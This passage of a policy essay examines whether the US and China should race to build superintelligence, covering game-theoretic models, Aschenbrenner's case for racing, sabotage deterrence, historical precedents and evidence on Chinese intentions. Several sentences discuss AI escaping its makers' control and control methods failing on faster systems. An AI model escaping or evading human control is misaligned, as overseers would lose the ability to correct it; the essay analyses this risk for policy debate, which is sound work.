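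In the model, teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns it is weak or closely pursued has to take risks to win. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead takes every precaution.

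This result helps advocates of racing, since it suggests that a race with one team far in front is much safer than a close one. But in the model a lead comes from luck. If a country tries to gain a lead by spending more, its rival may do the same, and the two may end up as close as before with less time for safety.

The finding about information also complicates arms control. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that trust also reduces the danger, and that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Inspections that confirm nobody is racing may therefore help, while intelligence reports that a rival is three months behind may do harm.

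Teams in the model can't stay out of the race, so the model can't show whether any of them should have entered. It also caps enmity at 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so no team ever considers it worse.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states, for which losing control of superintelligence can be much worse than losing to the other. It measures the harm from losing control, C, in multiples of the value of a safe victory. Each state either pauses or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and wins. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

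Take two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where the technology is fairly predictable. The paper's formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race, whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the technology is twice as uncertain, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is no longer a reliable way to win. When states are unequally matched, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because gambling is its only chance. The paper calls this subversion.

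Someone who equates catastrophe with human extinction will probably put C far above 9, and in the model, even a unilateral pause is then better than racing. Someone who takes it to mean something about as bad as losing a war will put C near 1, where both states race. Roussel and colleagues' 15% is also a judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers.

The paper's "pause" is also milder than a ban. In the model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, its system is perfectly safe. The model therefore compares a reckless route to superintelligence with a slow, safe one. A state that had to give up superintelligence altogether would lose more by pausing, and nobody knows whether the slow route would be perfectly safe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence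 until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

### The case for racing

The best-known argument for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In passages that Katzke and Futerman quote, Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and predicted "complete dominance" for whoever had it. If the stakes are that high, being left behind has a payoff far below zero, and racing makes sense even against a fairly trustworthy rival.

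Such a lead could arise suddenly if AI systems took over AI research. Each generation would help build a better one, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a head start of a few months might grow into an enormous gap. Conventional military advantages seldom grow like that, so a government that waited to see whether the danger was real might act too late.

Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make the technology safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that a "healthy lead" would give America "room to maneuver". America could "cash in" part of the lead by pausing during the intelligence explosion to work on alignment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival could do neither. This fits the result in *Racing to the Precipice*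 that a leader is more cautious the larger its lead.

The last part of the case for racing is distrust of China's promises. Cheating would be very tempting if the prize were control of the world, and a state that relied on a broken promise might not get a second chance. A proponent can therefore distrust China without thinking its leaders are unusually dishonest.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, illustrate the argument with numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of fatally losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A state that cares above all about its own survival will build. But this compares building only with stopping unilaterally. If an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, or if building added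 more than 10 percentage points of risk from war, the same state should hold back.

Later statements in favour of racing have often been less careful. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In these quotations, neither man mentions using a lead to make AI safer, the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that would most persuade someone worried about catastrophe.

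### What a decisive advantage would imply

Katzke and Futerman accept the race argument's premise that superintelligence would give America complete dominance, and argue that China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The threat would be especially grave if the system could disable the nuclear weapons China relies on to deter an attack. China might judge a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centres less dangerous than permanent submission.

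They see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But in that case China isn't racing to build it, and America has no need to hurry.
- America conceals how far it has got. This is unlikely, given the data centres, electricity, supply chains and researchers that such a project needs.
- China believes it can still win. In that case the race is close, and America has no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

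This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough for a year of safety work is also long enough for China to notice that it is losing. If Chinese spies can steal the system, America loses that lead, but preventing the theft gives China a stronger reason to attack.

A defender can reply that states rarely act on such reasoning, and Rendall and colleagues offer several reasons why. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, an attack might fail to destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think the danger is real, particularly if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way or a crisis had already begun over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The political scientist James Fearon,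 whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but America would also gain much less from winning the race.

The premises also bear on the risk of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up, so only a very fast leap is likely to produce a decisive advantage. Such a leap would leave the least time to learn how to control each new system, and control methods that worked on the previous one may fail. A system able to defeat every army on Earth would also be the worst one to lose control of. They claim that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should expect a higher risk of losing control than someone who doesn't, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

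This argument is persuasive about how bad the outcome could be, but less conclusive about how likely it is. Automated researchers might speed up safety work as well as other research, and some laboratories are counting on that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety work. And much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a system fails one.

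Even a controlled superintelligence could defeat the purpose of the race if that purpose is to protect democracy. A system that let America dominate other countries would also let whoever controlled it dominate other Americans. Katzke and Futerman point out that a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment might control it, and that a race would require building it quickly and secretly. A defender of racing could answer that an uncertain danger to American democracy is better than a near-certain Chinese autocracy. That may be right, but it requires weighing both risks, and advocates of racing often consider only the risk from China.

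One can avoid these objections by dropping the claim that the lead would be decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is closer to the truth. In their example, AI progresses through numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Winning would therefore require a very large lead, not just being ahead. How long leads last in practice is an empirical question, but theft and copying tend to shorten them.

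America would still have good reasons to compete for a smaller advantage, which could bring better weapons, a stronger economy and more influence over other countries. But its survival would no longer depend on winning, so a risk of extinction would be harder to justify.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the worked example's assumption that p is fixed. An American sprint gives China a reason to race and evidence that joint restraint is impossible, so the estimate that made racing look necessary may become correct because America acted on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what. That is a large concession, since many hawks think they are in exactly this situation. The two researchers respond that no rival is certain to race and that a government can influence the odds.

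Dung is an author of three of the four recent papers critical of racing discussed here (all except *The Manhattan Trap*), so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government could also discourage a rival from racing by threatening to wreck its project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state that tried to build superintelligence would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on its data centres.

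If the threat of sabotage worked, a country that held back alone would no longer be sure to lose. In the worked example, suppose sabotage raises the score for being left behind from 0 to 0.5, before the risk is subtracted. At r = 0.2, holding back would then make sense for America if the chance that China also holds back were above one third, rather than one half. A race might never start, which would give both sides more time for safety research and negotiation.

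Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several ways deterrence could fail. States may protect their projects so well against hackers that only missiles could stop them. One side may wrongly believe that the other is training a forbidden system, and strike. Deterrence also works only if both governments understand the threat and believe it. And it can't last forever, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres that an enemy can target. They can't tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would bring a greater risk of nuclear war, and they leave open whether states should adopt deterrence. They consider international agreements with inspections and penalties much more promising, though they admit that few people have worked out penalties strong enough.

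### What follows a win

The models generally end when somebody wins, though the winner would still have to decide what to do with its lead. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern lists ways America might use a year's lead. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, or seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes. It could share the technology to buy China off, or simply enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern rejects "ask the AI" as an answer because the AI might recommend an option the government had already refused to carry out.

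Aschenbrenner's answer was to use the lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow its government without intolerable losses. It would also have to want such a regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

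What America would do with its lead also affects the scores. If it would do nothing while China caught up, racing alone might score little higher than joint restraint, or even lower. If it would use force to keep its lead, the score should include the danger of war. An advocate who scores victory highly should explain what the victor would do.

### What the models cannot show

The values of r and p have to come from outside these models. Nobody has run this race before, so there is no record of how often it ends in catastrophe. Estimates rely instead on surveys of experts and judgements about Chinese intentions, and a small error in either can reverse a model's recommendation. In the worked example, when p is 0.6, racing is the better choice if r is 0.15, but restraint is better if r is 0.18.

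The players are also simpler than real countries. Roussel and colleagues leave several complications out of their model and suggest them as extensions. A president facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country over the long run, and a company may press for a race because it would profit from the contracts. Governments can change course when they learn something new, and they can choose something between a sprint and a full stop, such as continuing more slowly with stricter tests. The loser may also carry on and build its own superintelligence after the winner has finished, which would create another chance of disaster.

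Even a perfect model of national self-interest could show only what a government should do given how it scores each outcome, not whether it is entitled to choose those scores for everyone else. The scores count what the United States and China stand to gain or lose, but people in every other country would share the catastrophe without having had a say. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. A government that scores defeat as equal to extinction is rejecting that view.

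## What history shows about inevitable technologies and mistaken races

In the summer of 1942, when Compton was weighing the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, he and his colleagues believed they were racing Germany to build one. But German leaders had decided that June not to make a serious attempt. The Americans worked on the bomb for three more years and finished it.

Historical cases can test both arguments. If the inevitability argument is right, people nearly always build technologies that promise great wealth or power. The race argument holds only if governments can tell whether a rival is really racing.

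### Technological determinism

Technological determinism combines the claim that technology develops by a logic of its own with the claim that societies have to adapt to the results. Karl Marx made the second kind of claim when he predicted that railways would dissolve India's caste system, which still exists more than a century after his death. The argument that AI is inevitable depends only on the first.

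Critics usually use "determinism" as a reproach. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls the idea that AI is inevitable misleading and the most recent version of determinism. But some companies embrace the idea. Mechanize, a start-up dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", published a blog post titled "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sums up its message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". He answers that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others. Drago also co-founded a start-up, so both sides have a stake in the debate.

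Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, has a much better version of the inevitability argument. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that technology only opens a door, as opponents of determinism say, but that "military economic competition" then forces us through. Even if many groups ignore a new technology, once one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy that group or lose their resources to it. This can happen without anyone wanting the result, and even if most people dislike it.

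The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms in Japan for some 250 years, during which they also kept most foreigners out. The restrictions lasted about as long as this isolation. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

Dafoe's mechanism is the best scholarly support for the inevitability argument, but it works only if adopting the technology benefits the adopter. Competition gives nobody a reason to build a machine that ruins its owner, and Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, puts superintelligence that would probably destroy the world in that category. She allows that people might still build it by mistake, or because the harm would come only after the rewards. So the mechanism applies to AI that people can control, and also to uncontrollable AI that looks controllable.

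Even if competition eventually forces everyone to adopt a technology, that may take decades. Grace complains that people treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, though ten more years could matter a great deal to researchers trying to make AI safe.

### Cloned people and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Almost three decades later, nobody has proved that they have cloned a person. In December 2002, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed to have done it but never produced evidence. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, so the law is only part of the explanation. Safety is another part, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and no reputable doctor would offer patients a procedure that failed so often.

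Grace counts cloning and genetic modification among technologies that would make a country more competitive, and finds it striking that countries have barely pursued them, even without an explicit agreement not to. This is a fair objection to the view that every advantage gets used. But the advantage from cloning would be small and slow. A government that cloned its best physicists would wait more than twenty years to learn whether the clones wanted to be physicists, and it could get more physicists sooner by funding physics education. Dafoe's mechanism would hardly operate here, so the case is weak evidence about AI.

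Heritable genome editing is a closer test because it is cheaper and a small team can do it. It means changing an embryo's DNA so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this practical in the 2010s. The organisers of a 2015 international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus.

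In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against such editing had failed to stop one man with a modest laboratory, but his breach didn't start a race. China punished him when it could have celebrated a national first, and other countries didn't hurry to catch up. This restraint may not last, since American start-ups have more recently raised money for research on editing embryos.

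### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop germ weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear bombs, and they worried that poorer countries would copy them. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It banned the weapons for all its members but did not provide for inspections.

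The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The deception lasted about twenty years, until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

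People who doubt that China would keep a promise about AI can cite this case. The Soviet Union signed a treaty and broke it on an enormous scale, and Western governments couldn't prove it for years. But Soviet leaders also misjudged the race. They appear to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although Nixon had shut down the US programme. Inspections might have corrected both governments' beliefs.

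America doesn't seem to have suffered much from holding back on biological weapons while the Soviet Union cheated. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, so the Soviet program gave Moscow little usable advantage. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might gain far more, so a treaty on AI would need much better inspections than one on biological weapons.

### Giving up valuable technologies

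Cloning and germ weapons are easy to give up if they were never worth much. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace belongs to, has looked for harder cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The group has investigated three, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what was at stake in each.

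| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Start of the restraint | Who or what held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 or 2006, depending on how one counts | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Local protests that grew into national movements, and political decisions after accidents |
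| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards |

The estimates are rough, and some of this restraint probably did more harm than good. But these sums are large enough to show that people don't always do what is profitable.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how the restraint worked. Regulators took the blame if they approved something that went wrong but got little credit for approving something useful, so they had a strong incentive to refuse. Few executives would defy regulators and be treated as villains by the public and their own profession. Restraint could also make further restraint easier. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from about 1970. Companies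 then learned less about building them cheaply, and expensive plants were easier to oppose.

Small groups of scientists were surprisingly influential. Climate researchers avoided the subject of geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. This shows that a professional norm can hold back a lot of research and can also collapse quickly.

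The main weakness of this evidence, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the benefits of these technologies would have gone mostly to the public, and it isn't clear that anyone in a position to act could have kept much of them. Pfizer would have saved many lives by finishing its covid vaccine two months earlier, but it might not have earned much more. AI companies expect to keep a good share of the value they create, so they are more tempted to proceed.

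Even profitable inventions can go undeveloped for years when no one is trying to stop them. Grace mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed mould killing bacteria in 1928, but that nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She argues that if the economic pressure to develop penicillin was that weak, people have more freedom to choose their technologies than determinists suppose.

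Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gathered many military examples. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the planning stage.

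These governments cared about military power, which makes the cases more relevant to AI than cloning is. But Maas acknowledges that many of them stopped because a weapon looked too expensive, unworkable or redundant, and that bureaucratic quarrels ended other projects. He found only a few cases in which leaders held back because of the risks, a treaty, public pressure or their country's reputation. Those few cases are the ones that matter for AI, because few people think advanced AI would be useless.

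### The problem with lists

Researchers compiled these lists by looking for technologies that people had held back. The lists can show that restraint happens but not how often, because no one has counted the equally tempting technologies that people built. Maas has described a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, which would be a large share of 300 tempting technologies but a small share of 10,000.

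Many of the entries also need checking. Apart from its three case studies, AI Impacts lists airships, dietary rules and fracking as plausible cases that it hasn't investigated. Airships may have been abandoned because they were worse than aeroplanes. Maas says electric cars lost out in early twentieth-century America because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well.

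Any list of technologies that people have held back from is provisional, too. Gene-edited babies would have belonged on one in October 2018 but not a month later. A technology that people have resisted for fifty years can still arrive next year, and once it exists, they can't uninvent it.

Maas points to a bias in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but a proposal that a committee quietly rejected gets little mention in the historical record, if any. When historians find such a case, they may assume the technology would never have worked. Restraint could therefore be more common than it looks.

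A fairer test would pick technologies by how much wealth or power they promised at the time and then see what became of them. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts has done this, so nobody knows how often such technologies get built. The cases still refute the claim that people always build what they have strong reasons to build, so someone who thinks AI is inevitable has to explain what is special about AI.

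### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler understood that it might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941. At its peak in 1944, the programme cost 0.4% of American GDP.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. So there was no German bomb for the American one to deter. In the article's view, the American effort mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and it also gave Soviet spies information to steal.

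The same article accepts that the scientists were right to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems correct, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a one-in-ten chance of it justified a large effort. A government's decision to race can be reasonable even if what it believed about the race later proves wrong.

It is harder to defend what happened when better information arrived. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to stop Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed because he still feared that the Germans might find a shortcut. Towards the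 end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he decided that his presence "was no longer justified". He resigned and left before Christmas.

In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, John Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His colleagues had given the same reason as Rotblat for joining, and many had heard the same news about Germany. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason they gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

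Under Parfit's account of group harm, only someone who would stop if the others did can use the excuse "others are doing it." Rotblat met that condition, but the Manhattan Project as a whole did not. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, and it persuaded many decent people, but it was a new reason. They had justified the weapon by the threat from Germany. A government that builds advanced AI because of China should therefore be able to say what it would have to learn about China to stop.

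### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A month later, a secret report to President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. American analysts feared that these missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. At one point the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of them by 1960 or 1961.

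Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He later revealed that a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. As American Heritage puts it, "There was indeed a 'missile gap,' but the lead belonged to the Americans." Nikita Khrushchev had helped create the illusion of a Soviet lead by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

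According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American army and navy had doubted that the gap existed, but the officials who believed in it sidelined them. The true figures stayed secret for years, while America hurried to build missiles that leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. Ellsberg came to regard his part in this as the greatest mistake of his life.

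Governments also make the opposite mistake and underestimate their rivals. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst and a hawk, checked the forecasts of Soviet forces that American defence secretaries gave Congress after the missile gap. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (Wohlstetter, 1974) examined 51 predictions that went beyond what was already visibly under construction. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the top of the range in 42. On average, it added at least twice as many missiles as the secretaries had expected.

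Wohlstetter counted the predictions systematically, so his evidence is better than a pair of memorable stories. It undermines the idea that America always exaggerates its rivals' strength. But it doesn't show that the earlier missile gap was real, and the Soviet build-up of the 1960s may partly have been a response to the American one, as the security dilemma would predict.

Wohlstetter also denied that fear of a rival automatically produces an arms race. Robert McNamara gave the growth of Soviet forces as his reason for not building a large missile defence around American cities. He expected the Soviets to build more, so the defence no longer seemed worth its cost. Even if China is racing, America would still have to decide how to respond.

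One almost forgotten race was over AI itself. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a ten-year programme to develop what Maas calls "machines that think", partly because it feared that a Japanese project would take the lead in computing. The Japanese project fell short of its main goals. DARPA closed its own programme in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing.

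### When the rival really is racing

The Soviet Union did race for the atomic bomb. Stalin started a small programme during the war and made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Western secrecy had not stopped them. Western physicists had stopped publishing work on fission to avoid helping Germany, and in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that this suggested secret work on a bomb.

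The hydrogen bomb is the most useful precedent for advocates of racing. In October 1949 the American government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that America invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. Harry Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. America tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in 1953. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and pressed on.

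If Sakharov was right, the advisers could not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb by example alone. They might still have delayed the race at little risk, since America already had many atomic bombs and could detect a large Soviet test. Truman did not try the pledge, so nobody can know whether it would have delayed the race.

Winning the earlier race for the atomic bomb brought America less than one might expect. America was the only nuclear power for four years, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. America could have tried to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet nuclear programme by force, but chose not to.

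### Races without a winner

Scott Alexander thinks the nuclear race is a poor model for most technologies. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but did not let their countries rule the world, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, and there was no slightly worse version that could destroy only half a city. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI that was still useful.

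Alexander makes an exception for a very fast intelligence explosion, though he thinks an AI that rewrote itself that quickly would almost certainly escape its makers' control. He argues that some advocates of racing contradict themselves by dismissing the danger on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology and then treating second place as a disaster.

This is a good objection to a careless argument, but Alexander's examples, "all developed countries", leave out the countries that fell behind and suffered for it. Britain industrialised long before China did, and in the First Opium War of 1839–42 its steam-powered gunboats helped force China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Industrial technology had no single finishing line, but a lead of several decades helped Britain build an empire. A lead of a year or two would probably matter less, though Alexander allows that it might tip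 the balance in a badly timed war.

### How AI compares

AI has some of the features that made earlier technologies hard to hold back, and some that made them easier to control.

| Feature | Earlier cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit along the way | A half-built atomic bomb earns nothing | Each generation of models can bring in money to pay for the next |
| Copying | Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but their country still had to make plutonium | Anyone who steals a model's trained parameters can run it on rented chips |
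| Cost over time | Making bomb material is still slow and expensive | Better algorithms and chips make a given level of ability cheaper to train |
| Bottlenecks | Uranium enrichment needs specialised plants | A handful of companies, mostly in countries allied or friendly to America, make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them |
| Visibility | A germ weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory | The largest data centres need a city's worth of electricity, but a building does not reveal what runs inside it |
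| Damage from one breach | He Jiankui put a few children at risk | One uncontrolled system might endanger everyone |

Commercial value is probably the biggest obstacle to halting AI. Maas found that governments gave up technologies more easily when development took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing useful along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI. An American president could end a germ weapons programme by ordering his own officials to stop, but a halt to AI would cost investors, employees and customers a lot of money, and they would fight it.

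Chips give governments a kind of control over AI that they never had over germs. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced processors in one place or a few linked places, so inspectors could count the chips and governments could limit how much computation a developer uses. AI Impacts expects the history of nuclear power to be more relevant if dangerous AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment. It also warns that a data centre training a new model may look like one updating a search engine, a problem nuclear inspectors seldom face because a half-built reactor is hard to mistake for anything else. Inspectors would probably need access to records or to the chips themselves.

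Falling costs would weaken these controls over time. If a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train today and the cost halves every year, in ten years it would cost about $10 million, which thousands of companies and many criminals could afford. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how long costs would keep falling this fast. But limits based on large data centres would only delay the spread of dangerous systems unless governments also restricted the research and hardware that make training cheaper.

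If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that worked as well as nuclear regulation would still be inadequate, because even a few violations could be too many. By contrast, someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, as AI Impacts notes.

AI also makes it easier to misjudge a race. The engineer Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and provoke others into expensive attempts to match it. Khrushchev's bluff about missiles lasted about four years, until American satellites photographed the launch sites. Satellites can also photograph Chinese data centres, but the images can't show how capable the models inside are.

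## Is China racing, and what would a lead be worth?

The race argument depends on what China is trying to do and on how long a Chinese lead would last. Outsiders can't know what Chinese leaders privately intend, but they can read the government's plans, follow its spending and test Chinese models. That gives them more evidence than American analysts had about Soviet missiles under Khrushchev.

### What the Chinese government wants from AI

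In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People who believe that China is racing often cite the plan, but its headline targets for 2030 were commercial: a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) and related industries worth ten times as much. China could reach both without building anything like AGI.

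The government's more recent "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) report in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that China already uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, runs 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. They expect wide use of AI to matter more in most industries than a slightly better model, and think China may be years ahead in putting it to use. If so, America could keep the best models and still lose much of the economic contest.

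Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in a 2025 article for The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They said most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was close and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. They added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies are racing one another and using China to justify it, invoking the Chinese threat when they ask for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation.

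The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project is only weak evidence that China isn't racing. Private companies are running the American race, so China could also be racing without a state project. Public spending is slightly better evidence. In 2024 the Chinese government and state banks set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in early 2025 the state started an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). These are only two funds among many, and local governments also invest. But the larger one went to making China less dependent on foreign chips, and both are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the leading AI companies are investing to pursue AGI.

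Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was getting advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the eventual goal. Alibaba had promised that year to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Even the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called in April 2023 for attention to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

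So Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are probably right about the Chinese state as it was in 2025, but their finding does not cover every Chinese laboratory, and it could go out of date. A dramatic American success might change Xi Jinping's mind about AGI, as Hiroshima changed Stalin's about the bomb.

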